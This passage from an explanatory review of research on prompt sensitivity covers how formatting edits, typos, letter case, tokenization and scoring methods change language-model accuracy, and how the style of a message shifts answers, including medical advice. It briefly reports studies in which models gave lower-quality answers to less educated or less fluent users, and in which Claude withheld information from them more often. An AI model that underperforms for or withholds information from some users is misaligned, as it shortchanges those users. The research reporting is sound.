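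A single edit could have an effect this large. In one task, the model had to decide which of four kinds of stereotype a passage contained. Replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the version with colons pushed the model towards wrong labels.

Most single formatting edits changed accuracy by less than five points. The share with larger effects depended on how Sclar and colleagues scored the answers. It was 11% when they compared the probabilities of the permitted answers, and 24% when they checked whether the model's text began with the expected answer.

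Testing every layout on every item requires many model calls, so the search tool FormatSpread works with a fixed number of calls. It spends half of them looking for the best layout and half looking for the worst, and tests the most likely candidates most often. With 320 layouts, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Trying more layouts can increase the true spread but never reduce it. For about 17% of tasks, going from 10 layouts to 20 would add at least five points. Spreads from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies tried similar numbers of layouts.

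Sclar and colleagues found no layout that was best for every model. When they compared Llama 2 13B with the larger 70B version, a model that led by at least two points in one layout trailed by at least two in another 14% of the time. Small improvements didn't reliably lead to a good layout either. When they made two edits in a row, accuracy rose both times or fell both times in about a third of cases, which is what random ordering would produce.

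Worked examples reduce the effect in some tests. Zhuo and colleagues found that, for the models they tested, adding the first example lowered PromptSensiScore, a measure of prompt sensitivity, more than adding later ones. Sclar and colleagues still found large spreads between formats with five examples. Rewording can matter as much as layout for models of this generation. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier result showing a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama 2 70B Chat.

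### Newer models and more kinds of edit

The October 2026 version of Brittlebench covers newer models and many more edits. Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. Their main results come from six multiple-choice benchmarks. MMLU, ARC and GPQA test knowledge from school to graduate level, TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, and MathQA and LogiQA test mathematics and logic.

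They grouped the edits into four types:

- Word-level edits include typos, deleted stopwords, split or merged words and extra spaces.
- Padding adds five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrasing changes the vocabulary, the sentence structure or both.

The table gives results for five of the eight models, prompted without worked examples. Each loss is averaged over the six benchmarks and is for the most damaging edit of its type, so a typical edit does less harm.

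| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level loss | Padding loss | Augmentation loss | Paraphrasing loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 points | 1.9 points | 1.6 points | 0.4 points |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 points | 0.8 points | 4.8 points | 5.7 points |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 points | 5.4 points | 0.8 points | 0.5 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 points | 6.7 points | 1.9 points | 0.9 points |
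| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 points | 21.6 points | 14.8 points | 0.0 points |

Some of the word-level edits are large. By default, the typo program gives each word a 50% chance of an error, a far higher error rate than most people have. The edits that change only formatting had mixed effects on Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy. Runs of extra spaces lowered it by 6.5 points, but spaces around punctuation lowered it by 0.2. Quotation marks at both ends lowered it by 1.9 points, while spaces at both ends raised it by 1.5.

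GPT-5's average losses depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. When Romanou and colleagues repeatedly resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% range was 4.1 to 17.2 points for its word-level loss and 0.7 to 12.4 points for its paraphrasing loss.

Several edits together usually hurt performance more than a single edit. On MMLU, some pairs of edits lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy by up to about 45%, and applying the same two edits in a different order changed the result.

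Tasks that require longer answers can fail in other ways. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, word-level edits reduced Llama 3.3 70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8%. The model often copied the errors from the prompt into its own code, for example by writing the variable "number" as "numbe r". The program would then not run, even if the model had understood the question and the logic was right.

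Edits also changed how the models ranked against each other. Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open models on each task before and after each edit, and the order changed in 63% of cases. That figure makes the effect sound larger than it is, because it counts even a swap between two neighbouring models. Edits to quotation marks and line breaks changed the rankings most, while edits to spaces around punctuation had little effect. The 63% figure doesn't cover Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.

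Prompts accounted for about half of the total variance for most open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. On MMLU and GPQA, the share was over half. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models now have similar knowledge of these subjects, so their robustness to edits explains more of the remaining variance. This fits the invented example above, in which brittleness rose when the questions were closer to equally easy for the model.

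Chain-of-thought prompting, which tells a model to reason in writing before it answers, only slightly reduced the effect of typos, deleted stopwords and extra spaces when Romanou and colleagues tested it on Claude Opus 4.5. Without written reasoning, these edits lowered accuracy by 2.79 points, from 92.00% to 89.21%. With it, they lowered accuracy by 2.38 points, from 93.02% to 90.64%, which is about 15% less. Another model, acting as a judge, rated the written reasoning as worse when the prompt had been edited, which may be why the benefit was so small.

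### Separating the prompt from ordinary variation

Romanou and colleagues ran each version of a prompt only once, so they attributed any change in the answer to the prompt, even if rerunning the same prompt would also have changed it. They therefore describe the prompt's share of the variance as an upper limit. They ran Claude at temperature zero, but this doesn't prevent numerical non-determinism.

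Run-to-run variation raises accuracy about as often as it lowers it, so it is unlikely to reduce average accuracy by six points over thousands of questions. But it could easily account for part of the brittleness scores and some of the changes in rank between closely matched models.

A study of repeated answers suggests how large that part could be. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 programming problems, using two prompts and running each five times. With temperature set to 0.3 for most models, about 20% of problems had both passes and failures across five identical requests. For the median model, run-to-run variation made up about 26% of the variance in individual results. This is close to the "more than a quarter" that Romanou and colleagues attribute to prompts for commercial models, but it arose between runs of the same prompt.

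The two percentages come from different tasks and settings, so run-to-run variation may have been much smaller in Brittlebench. Still, a brittleness score of 25% means little without measuring how much answers vary when the prompt stays the same. Zhou and colleagues could not determine how much their own two prompts affected accuracy, because with 99 problems they could not reliably detect a difference of less than about five points.

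Researchers can separate the effect of formatting from random variation between runs by running every version of every question several times. The variance then has three parts: differences between questions, differences between versions of the same question after averaging over runs, and differences between runs of the same version. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) keeps each question's prompt fixed, so it separates only the first and third parts.

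Bellibatlu and colleagues use a simpler method. They give a judge the same item four times, twice with one instruction and twice with a reworded one. They then subtract how often its verdicts match on identical prompts from how often they match across wordings. If a judge gives the same verdict 96% of the time when the prompt is identical and 90% when the wording changes, the rewording has reduced agreement by six points.

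This subtraction can fail when a judge is very inconsistent, because there is little agreement left for rewording to remove. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions where agreement on identical prompts is below 90%. Across 25 judges and 880 items, rewording reduced agreement on all four of their tasks, and on two the effect exceeded the threshold they had set for practical importance. The effect on one-to-five ratings of a summary's coherence was about three times as large as on any other task. Two of their four claims did not hold up once they allowed for similarities between judges from the same company. Overall, the evidence that wording has a real effect is good, but the size of the effect depends on the task.

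### How much of the effect comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring rather than the models. They criticise two common scoring methods. Rigid matching accepts an answer only in a particular form, so it can mark a correct answer wrong for its wording. Log-likelihood scoring ignores the written answer and compares the probabilities the model gives to the permitted options. If the model was about to write "The answer is B", the letters A to D may all have tiny probabilities at the first token, and the most probable of them may not be B.

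Hua and colleagues gave seven models questions from six benchmarks in 12 prompt templates, using greedy decoding. They scored the answers with the usual methods and also with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which judged whether each answer matched the correct one in meaning. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under log-likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemini judged the answers, the standard deviation was only 0.5 points.

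The models' ranking also became more stable with the judge. Hua and colleagues measured the agreement between rankings from different templates on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, agreement rose from 0.30 to 0.92. The judge made almost no difference on a mathematics benchmark, where the usual scoring already recognised equivalent expressions. This supports their argument, because the improvement came where the original scoring was crude.

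The judge is itself a language model and is also sensitive to wording, but Hua and colleagues kept its instructions largely fixed while they varied the prompts under test. Its verdicts also closely matched those of people who read 600 answers per benchmark. Comparing an answer with a known solution is easier than rating the coherence of a summary, so the results from *JudgeSense* do not undermine this use of a judge.

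Sclar and colleagues mainly compared the probabilities of permitted answers, as in the log-likelihood scoring that Hua and colleagues criticise. The 76-point figure is therefore poor evidence that a person reading complete answers would see accuracy change that much, but it still shows that punctuation can greatly change a model's probabilities.

Some of the accuracy losses in Brittlebench may also come from its scoring, which accepts only an option placed inside a special answer tag. When prompts included worked examples, adding quotation marks at both ends lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 33.1% to 10.7%. Guessing would score roughly 20% to 25% on most of these benchmarks, so many answers were probably missing or in the wrong form. The chain-of-thought analysis left out questions whose answers the software could not extract. In that analysis, three word-level edits lowered Claude's accuracy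 by 2.79 points when it answered without written reasoning, compared with an average of 5.11 points for the same edits in the main results. Unreadable answers could explain part of the difference, although the two analyses may also weight the benchmarks differently.

Other findings hold despite the objection. On GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, using the judge raised agreement between rankings of the four open models only from 0.15 to 0.50, so the rankings still depended heavily on the template. The effects Bellibatlu and colleagues found also remain, because their judges chose from a small set of labels and the researchers subtracted the variation between identical prompts.

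The strongest remaining evidence is a human check by Hua and colleagues, in which people assessed one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark in all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the answers were correct in some templates and wrong in others. On GPQA, that share was 48%.

Hua and colleagues regard this as evidence that templates have little effect, and they are right about average accuracy. Agreement across all 12 templates is also a strict test. If each template had an independent 2.6% chance of changing the result, 27% of questions would still show a change in at least one template. But someone who asks a single question can't rely on the average, because they may happen to choose a wording that gives a wrong answer.

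### Stable averages and unstable answers

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) studied this difference directly, using newer models such as GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They placed about 10,000 tokens of random letter strings before benchmark questions. This adds text instead of changing the format, but it counts as a meaning-preserving change because the question and its correct answer stay the same.

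For each question, the researchers sampled 20 answers without the extra text and 20 with it, two for each of ten random texts. Even if the text had no effect, the two sets would differ somewhat by chance. To estimate that chance difference, they repeatedly simulated the experiment using only answers sampled without the extra text. They then subtracted the average simulated difference from their measurements.

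The table shows results for five models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The second column gives the change in average accuracy. The third gives the average size of the change per question, whether up or down. The fourth gives the average loss on the 10% of questions with the largest losses. The third and fourth columns include the correction for chance.

| Model | Average accuracy | Change per question | Loss on worst-hit tenth |
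|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 points | 2.4 points | 10.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 points | 4.6 points | 26.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 points | 4.8 points | 15.9 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +2.3 points | 5.9 points | 17.6 points |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 points | 8.3 points | 47.3 points |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro became 15.9 points less likely to answer correctly on its worst-hit questions, but its average accuracy barely changed because it improved on others. GPT-5.5 was the most stable of the models that answered without reasoning first. Its average accuracy changed by less than one point on each of the study's four benchmarks, but fell by between 4.3 and 12.2 points on the worst-hit tenth of questions. Even ten tokens of nonsense had a measurable effect.

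The affected questions differed between models. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was zero, so a tester cannot find one model's fragile questions by testing another. Ambiguous wording did not predict the changes either. Answers tended to change more on questions where a model's answers were already mixed, but this did not predict whether the extra text would help or hurt.

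Reasoning helped much more here than in Brittlebench. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to reason step by step, its average change per question on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points, and its loss on the worst-hit tenth fell from 19.7 to 6.4. One possible reason is that meaningless text leaves the question intact for the model to work through, whereas typos and deleted words damage it. The studies also measured different things, since Romanou and colleagues looked only at the net loss in accuracy.

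Raising the reasoning effort from medium to high did not reduce the loss on the worst-hit questions for either GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. At high effort, GPT-5.4 made few of the calculation errors that the extra text had caused before, but it still sometimes applied the wrong rule or solved a different problem from the one asked.

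## What changes when only the letter case changes

Changing the letter case of a prompt keeps every word, space and punctuation mark the same, but the model receives different tokens, so its answer can change. How much it changes depends heavily on whether the whole prompt changes case or only part of it.

### One sentence in four versions

A person could type "Running is unbelievably tiring" normally, in lower case, in capitals or in alternating case. Dillitzer and colleagues list how several tokenizers split two of these words. The table shows the tokens for Llama 3, separated by plus signs.

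| Version | Tokens for "running" | Tokens for "unbelievably" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running is unbelievably tiring | Running | un + belie + vably | 4 |
| running is unbelievably tiring | running | un + belie + vably | 4 |
| RUNNING IS UNBELIEVABLY TIRING | RUN + NING | UN + BEL + IE + V + AB + LY | 8 |
| RuNnInG Is UnBeLiEvAbLy TiRiNg | Ru + N + n + In + G | Un + Be + Li + Ev + Ab + Ly | 11 |

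These splits are for each word on its own. They can differ inside a sentence because many tokenizers attach the space before a word to its first token. They also differ between models. Gemma 2's tokenizer keeps "RUNNING" as one token, while Mistral's splits it into three and "UNBELIEVABLY" into seven.

Capitals produce more tokens because tokenizers usually give single tokens to the most common strings in a sample of text, and few people write whole words in capitals. *UniCase* (2020) describes a model that stores a word's case separately from the word, and compares it with RoBERTa, a standard model of the time. On a set of language-understanding tasks, RoBERTa scored 5.88 points lower than the new model when the text was in capitals. *UniCase* suggests that this was because RoBERTa's tokenizer broke up words in capitals and its training data contained few of them. The gap was significant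 only for capitals, not for lower case.

Typing a prompt in lower case changes much less than typing it in capitals, because most letters in ordinary English are already lower case. It changes only the tokens that contained a capital letter, such as the first word of a sentence, a name or "I". Dillitzer and colleagues used the Qwen2.5 7B tokenizer to count the tokens in benchmark prompts, which averaged 202 tokens. Lower case reduced the count by 0.06%, while capitals raised it by 7.74%.

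The model then looks up a starting vector for each token, a long list of numbers that its layers go on to change. "Running" and "running" have separate vectors. Training may make the two similar, but nothing in the model's design makes them equal. In the lower-case version of the example, only the first word starts from a different vector. The other words' vectors differ from those in the original only after the layers add information from the first word. In the all-capitals version, nearly every position starts from a different vector, and there are more positions.

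### How attention spreads the difference

Attention carries information between positions. Each layer contains many attention heads, which are separate copies of the attention operation. For each position, a head scores that position and all earlier ones for relevance. Softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, so a larger weight for one position leaves less for the others. The head combines information from the positions in proportion to their weights.

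This makes attention to a whole word tricky to measure. Suppose four words are one token each and a head gives them equal scores, so each has a weight of 25%. If one word splits into two tokens and all the scores stay equal, each of the five tokens has a weight of 20%, and the split word's share rises to 40% only because it has more tokens.

### Re-casing the prompt and re-casing the answer

The most detailed study of letter case so far is *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, which Dillitzer and colleagues published in August 2026. They tested 13 open models with up to about 20 billion parameters. Nine process only text, and the other four also process images. Two models in each group reason before they answer.

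The researchers used 15 casing schemes. Three applied one style to the whole prompt: all capitals, all lower case, or a capital at the start of every word. The other 12 gave the correct answer a different style from the text around it. For example, the options for a question about the hottest planet might read "mercury, VENUS, mars, jupiter". The researchers used the benchmark's answer key to find the text to change.

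They did this to see how a model responds when one piece of text stands out, and they don't present it as a way to improve performance. Anyone who could capitalise the correct answer would already know it. The accuracy gains therefore show that models can pick up a hint, but not how they respond to a person who types everything in lower case.

The table shows separately how the two kinds of change affect MMLU-Pro accuracy, in percentage points, for the seven text models that answer directly. In the last two columns, the rest of the prompt keeps its normal case.

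| Model | Normal accuracy | Whole prompt in lower case | Whole prompt in capitals | Correct answer in capitals | Correct answer in alternating case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.5% | −0.1 | +0.2 | +8.5 | −3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.6% | −0.2 | −1.5 | +14.6 | −9.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.5% | −0.4 | −1.2 | +2.8 | +2.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.9% | +0.3 | −1.1 | +7.2 | −6.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 29.8% | −0.2 | −0.2 | +14.8 | −8.1 |
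| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.1% | +0.2 | +0.5 | +1.8 | −7.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 52.7% | −0.3 | −1.0 | +8.4 | −1.6 |

For Llama 3.1 8B, capitalising only the correct answer had almost ten times as large an effect as capitalising the whole prompt. Its MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from 29.59% to 28.10% with the whole prompt in capitals and to 29.43% with it all in lower case. The scores are consistent with a test of 1,203 questions, so the model gave two fewer correct answers in lower case.

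On ARC-Challenge, the same model's accuracy rose from 72.65% to 75.21% in capitals and 73.50% in lower case. These scores are consistent with a test of only 117 questions, so the gains would be three questions and one question. Even if only those three results changed, all three would move in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time. The largest ARC change from re-casing a whole prompt was in Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, which lost seven questions, or 6 percentage points, when everything was in capitals. Lower case never changed a model's ARC score by more than two questions.

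Lower case had its largest effect on programming. Qwen2.5 7B solved 11.9% of the HumanEval problems in their normal form and 17.0% in lower case, a difference of about eight problems. Dillitzer and colleagues found the same improvement when they capitalised a target passage in each problem, and they attribute it to the extra attention the passage received. But lower case produced an equal gain with almost no change in attention to the passage, so attention is a doubtful explanation. Lower-casing a programming problem may also change its meaning, because many programming languages are case-sensitive.

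### More attention, but not always better answers

The researchers measured attention in each model's last layer after it had read the prompt but before it wrote anything. They averaged the attention weights over the heads and summed them over the tokens in the correct answer. In Qwen2.5 7B, the answer's average share of attention across three benchmarks rose by 2.77 percentage points when only the answer was in alternating case, and by 2.06 points when only the answer was in capitals. Putting the whole prompt in capitals raised it by 1.16 points. Lower case changed it by less than 0.4 points. The researchers saw similar patterns in German, Spanish and Russian.

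Since the method adds up attention across tokens, some of this rise may come from words splitting into more tokens. Dillitzer and colleagues argue against that explanation in two ways. First, they compare two prompts that both put the answer in alternating case. The prompt with the surrounding text in capitals had 10.8% more tokens than normal, and the one with it in lower case had 4.4% more, yet attention to the answer rose by similar amounts. This comparison is weak because the capitalised prompt's additional tokens lie outside the answer, and only the number inside it matters.

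Their second argument is better. They looked at short sentences in which, they report, changing a word's case did not change the tokenization. Attention to the word still rose by 2.35 points in alternating case and 0.54 points in capitals. They also say the token IDs were unchanged, but that can't be right, because the model would then have received identical input and its attention could not have changed. Presumably only the number of tokens stayed the same. If so, extra tokens don't explain the whole effect, though they could still account for part of the larger shifts on the benchmarks.

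Attention predicted accuracy poorly. Alternating case drew the most attention to the correct answer but usually made the model less likely to choose it. On ARC-Challenge, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 72.65% to 43.59%. Dillitzer and colleagues suggest that alternating case makes the answer harder to understand and takes attention away from the rest of the prompt.

Another of their results makes this less convincing for that model. When they put everything except the correct answer in alternating case, its score was 74.36%, slightly higher than normal, although nearly all the text should have been harder to read. The model may have avoided options that looked odd. On the same prompts, Llama 3.2 3B's score fell from 71.79% to 58.97%, so difficulty in reading probably matters as well. Putting the whole prompt in alternating case would have helped to separate these explanations, but none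 of the schemes did this.

The researchers also asked Qwen2.5 7B which word in a sentence had received its "primary focus", using 500 sentences that each contained one chosen word. The model named that word 12.6% of the time when the sentence was typed normally, 92.6% when the word was in capitals and 81.8% when it was in alternating case. Changing the case of the whole sentence made almost no difference. The researchers take these results as evidence that the model's reports match its attention. But the model could have given the same answers by picking the word that looked unusual, as a person would, without any access to its own attention weights.

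### Why the reasoning models looked stable

Letter case seemed to have almost no effect on the two text models that reason before answering. Attention to the correct answer rose by at most 0.23 percentage points in Qwen3-4B-Thinking and 0.07 in gpt-oss-20B, and accuracy mostly stayed within half a percentage point of normal. Dillitzer and colleagues propose that reasoning reduces the effect of letter case by turning the text into more abstract ideas and discarding details such as capitals.

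The accuracy results can't support this, because both models scored far below random guessing even on normal prompts, which left almost no room for their scores to fall. Qwen3-4B-Thinking answered 3.74% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, and gpt-oss-20B answered 0.33% (four of 1,203). Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so random guessing would score about 10%. Something in the test probably kept correct answers from being counted, such as a length limit that stopped the models before they finished reasoning.

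The attention results can't show that reasoning filtered anything out, because the researchers measured attention before the models had written any reasoning. The shifts were also small partly because these models gave the answer so little attention to begin with. On ARC-Challenge, alternating case raised the answer's share of attention from about 0.6% to 1.0% in Qwen3-4B-Thinking and from 6.1% to 10.4% in Qwen2.5 7B, an increase of roughly two thirds in both models.

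The results from the four models that process images also don't show that reasoning protects against changes in letter case. The researchers changed the case of an object's name, or of the words around it, in a short description that accompanied a picture. On average across the models and case schemes, attention to the picture fell by 12.4% as more went to the text. The largest fall, 43.7%, was in a model that reasons before answering. Reasoning may still make final answers less sensitive to letter case, but this study doesn't establish this.

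### When the model has to copy the letter

Letter case can matter much more in the labels of a multiple-choice question, where the model has to reproduce a letter from the prompt. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* by giving seven open models five benchmarks of questions about images. They used 48 formats, which varied the labels, the punctuation around each label and the separator between options. They turned sampling off and repeated each question with the options in different positions, so that a preference for one position would not distort the results.

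The table shows accuracy for two of the models on A-OKVQA, a test of general knowledge about pictures, with commas between the options.

| Label style | LLaVA-OneVision, capital labels | LLaVA-OneVision, lower-case labels | Qwen2.5-VL, capital labels | Qwen2.5-VL, lower-case labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. or a. | 89.85% | 89.54% | 87.31% | 87.21% |
| A: or a: | 90.42% | 90.07% | 86.97% | 87.03% |
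| A) or a) | 90.61% | 90.33% | 87.23% | 86.99% |
| (A) or (a) | 90.59% | 3.82% | 87.56% | 87.36% |

In seven of the eight comparisons, letter case made almost no difference. In the eighth, changing "(A)" to "(a)" reduced LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy by 87 points. The model could still understand the pictures, but only 4.39% of its replies to the "(a)" version were valid labels. About 87% of those were correct. Rosenthal and colleagues accepted only exact matches, so "A" was correct but "A." and "A)" were wrong. Putting each option on a new line, instead of separating them with commas, raised the model's accuracy to 42.4%.

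The tokenizer may be part of the cause. It can split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the plain token "A" never appears among the options. A model that answers by copying a label then has to map "(A" to "A". Several models did worse in formats where the tokenizer merged the label and bracket, while Gemma 3, whose tokenizer always kept them separate, varied least in accuracy.

But merging alone can't explain the gap between capitals and lower case. LLaVA-OneVision's tokenizer merges the bracket with the letter in both "(A)" and "(a)", yet the model failed only on "(a)". Qwen2.5-VL uses the same type of tokenizer and handled both. A model also doesn't need the merged and plain tokens to start from similar vectors to succeed. Their average similarity was 0.27 for LLaVA-OneVision and 0.24 for Qwen2.5-VL, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated.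 LLaVA-OneVision may have learned in training to connect "(A" with "A" but not "(a" with "a".

Averaged over all the models, benchmarks and formats, accuracy was 6 points higher with capital labels than with lower-case ones. That average combines many cases with little or no difference and a few large failures, so it doesn't describe a typical model. Smaller effects also appeared where almost every reply was valid. On MME-RealWorld-Lite, a harder benchmark with five options per question, Qwen2.5-VL scored lower with lower-case labels in all 12 combinations of punctuation and separator, by about 2 points on average. Sampling was off and each format had 9,595 questions, so a difference this consistent is unlikely to be noise.

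Rosenthal and colleagues also asked each model which format it would prefer. Six of the seven chose capital letters, and their chosen formats ranked between 5th and 15th out of 48 on average. The models may be able to predict somewhat which formats work well for them. But since the six made nearly the same choice, they may only have been repeating the most common way to write a multiple-choice question.

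### What is known about typing in lower case

The whole-prompt results from Dillitzer and colleagues most closely match how people type when they don't bother with capitals. Across the seven models that answered directly, lower case reduced MMLU-Pro accuracy by an average of 0.1 points, and no model's score changed by more than 0.4. On SQuADv2, a reading test, the number of exactly correct answers never changed by more than two. Lower case therefore has little effect on the average score of small models answering questions with a known answer.

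Individual answers can still change when the average stays steady, as they did when Zhang and colleagues placed random text before questions. Dillitzer and colleagues report only totals, so a net loss of two correct answers could mean that only two results changed, or that 50 went from right to wrong and 48 from wrong to right.

There is even less evidence for leading commercial models. Rosenthal and colleagues tested two smaller versions of GPT-5.2 and found that accuracy varied by about 4 points across the 48 formats, but they don't break this down by letter case. The nearest result for ordinary messages comes from MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, which reports that typos, extra white space and colourful language in patients' messages made a model less accurate. People who skip capitals often skip punctuation and leave typos too, so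 a real lower-case message may differ from a careful one in several ways.

None of these studies measured how letter case affects open-ended questions such as the one about a favourite animal. Dropping the capital from "What" changes only one word of that question, which suggests a small shift in the logits. But as with rounding errors, a small shift matters more when several answers are plausible. A model could therefore answer factual questions the same way in uppercase or lowercase and still name the dolphin noticeably more often when the question starts with a lowercase letter.

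## Why models respond to the form of a question

Capitals, spelling and punctuation can change a question's meaning or show what kind of reply would be useful. Whether two prompts with the same meaning should get the same answer therefore depends on what counts as meaning.

### When letter case carries meaning

Changing capital letters to lowercase can change a question's meaning, and therefore its correct answer. "Which Polish brands are best?" is about companies from Poland, but "Which polish brands are best?" is about products for shoes or nails. Similarly, "Who sells US gas?" is about gas from the United States, but "Who sells us gas?" is about the speaker's own supplier.

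Lower case is harder to interpret when the writer uses no capitals at all. Suppose a question is equally likely to be about Poland or shoe polish, and careful writers capitalise the nationality 98% of the time and never capitalise the product. If a careful writer types "polish", the chance that they mean the nationality is only about 2%. If the writer never uses capitals, the chance is still 50%. A model therefore has to consider the form of the whole message to interpret one word, and sometimes it should ask which meaning the writer intended.

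Capitals can also show emphasis. "I never said SHE took the money" suggests that the speaker accused someone else, while "I never said she TOOK the money" suggests that she may have borrowed it. Even small models respond to such cues. Dillitzer and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B usually named the capitalised word as the focus of a sentence.

In technical text, changing the case of one letter can change the meaning. In the programming language Python, "True" is a value but "true" normally causes an error, and "total" and "Total" are two different variables. The power output of a laser pointer is about 5 mW, while that of a large wind turbine is about 5 MW, a billion times as much.

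A hurried message is a less clear-cut case. Someone who types "quick q, can i take ibuprofen w my blood pressure pills" probably wants a shorter and more casual reply than someone who writes a careful paragraph, so it is sensible for a model to adjust its tone and length. But ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and interact with some of these medicines, so both people need the same warning. If the two replies would lead a reader to do the same thing, they differ only in presentation. However, a much shorter reply has to leave something out, so changing the length can also affect the substance.

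The favourite-animal question has no correct answer. A casual question may deserve a casual reply, but a missing capital letter isn't a reason for the model to choose dolphins over another animal.

### Style as evidence about the writer

One explanation for prompt sensitivity is how models learn. Before a company trains a model to act as an assistant, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of text. Text without capitals is common in chats and rare in textbooks, and what follows it tends to be short and informal. A model can therefore predict better by using letter case as evidence about the writer and the setting.

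A formula shows how this could affect an answer:

P(token | prompt) = Σₛ P(s | prompt) × P(token | s, prompt)

Here s is a possible setting, such as a casual chat or a formal interview. The first factor is the probability of that setting given the prompt, and the second is the probability of the token in that setting. Suppose that people name the dolphin 60% of the time in casual chats and 30% of the time in formal interviews. If the capitalised question gives "casual chat" a probability of one third, dolphin's probability is 0.40. If the lower-case question raises the probability of a casual chat to two thirds, dolphin's probability rises to 0.50. These probabilities match those in the earlier worked example. A real model need not do this calculation, but its training favours parameters that produce similar results.

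Models do tend to match the style of the text they continue. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, took conversations from radio interviews, film scripts and a collection of everyday dialogues, and had 16 models write one speaker's lines. They scored how well each reply matched the length of the line before it:

1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

where a and b are the two lengths. A 30-word reply to a 10-word message scores 0.5, and a 12-word reply scores 0.91.

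Testing each model on all three collections gave 48 comparisons. The models matched length significantly better than randomly chosen lines did in 39 of them, and better than the original human replies in 30. Versions with only the initial training generally matched style more closely than versions trained further to follow instructions, which fits the idea that the habit comes from learning to continue text. But Blevins and colleagues told the models to continue a conversation, which invites imitation more than an ordinary question does. They also did not measure letter case.

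In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) changed the style of requests directly by having a model translate each of a set of real Chinese writing prompts into English at several levels of skill. They scored the English from 1 to 4 on five dimensions, including mechanics, which covers spelling, punctuation, capitalisation and formatting. They then gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 open models and had another model rate the replies from 1 to 5.

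The replies seldom copied spelling or grammar mistakes, but they did reflect how well organised the prompt was and how rich its vocabulary was. Replies to less fluent prompts were also worse overall. Each extra point a prompt scored on a dimension went with a reply that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher, and mechanics had one of the larger effects. For comparison, a tenfold increase in model size went with a gain of about 0.21 points.

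Lost meaning could explain some of this gap. People who checked 100 of the translations gave them an average of 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the original meaning. The judge was given an accurate translation of the original request, so it could mark down a reply that correctly answered a garbled version. Its ratings correlated only moderately with people's ratings (0.55). Because mechanics combines four features, the study does not show how much capital letters matter by themselves.

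Neither experiment shows that a model infers what the writer is like. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested this more directly by asking six leading models to match three short texts to three real people of known age and gender. In one item, the young person's text was formal, and most models chose the wrong writer and expressed high confidence. They evidently treated formality as a sign that the writer was older. But this is a small case study, and it asked the models to guess who wrote each text. Models may not make such guesses when answering an ordinary question.

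Models can also make such guesses without being asked. *Probing Latent Colombian Identity Inferences in Qwen2.5-7B with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes earlier work by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. The tool indicated that a model had inferred that a user was Russian before the text made this clear. However, the cue was a mention of vodka, which is content rather than form. The tool can also produce false descriptions, so the Colombian study includes neutral prompts as a check.

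Guesses about the user matter most if they affect the quality of the answer. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that older models did worse for people with less education or weaker English, and worst for people with both. Claude also withheld information more often from less educated users. These studies support three separate steps: models match style, can use it to guess who is writing, and can treat groups of users differently. None of the studies traces the effect of a missing capital letter through all three steps to a changed answer.

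### How the form of a message changed medical advice

The most detailed evidence that form can change the substance of advice comes from medicine. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) edited patients' messages in nine ways that should not affect their treatment. They used 147 health questions from Reddit and 61 cancer cases written by GPT-4, and tested GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model called Palmyra-Med.

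Five of the edits followed simple rules: all lower case, all capitals, typos in 3% of characters, extra spaces or line breaks, and exclamation marks in place of full stops. Llama 3 8B made the other four, which swapped the patient's gender, removed it, made the language more uncertain, or made it more colourful. According to MIT News, the edits imitate how particular groups of patients might write. Typos and extra spaces, for example, imitate the writing of people with limited English or little experience with technology.

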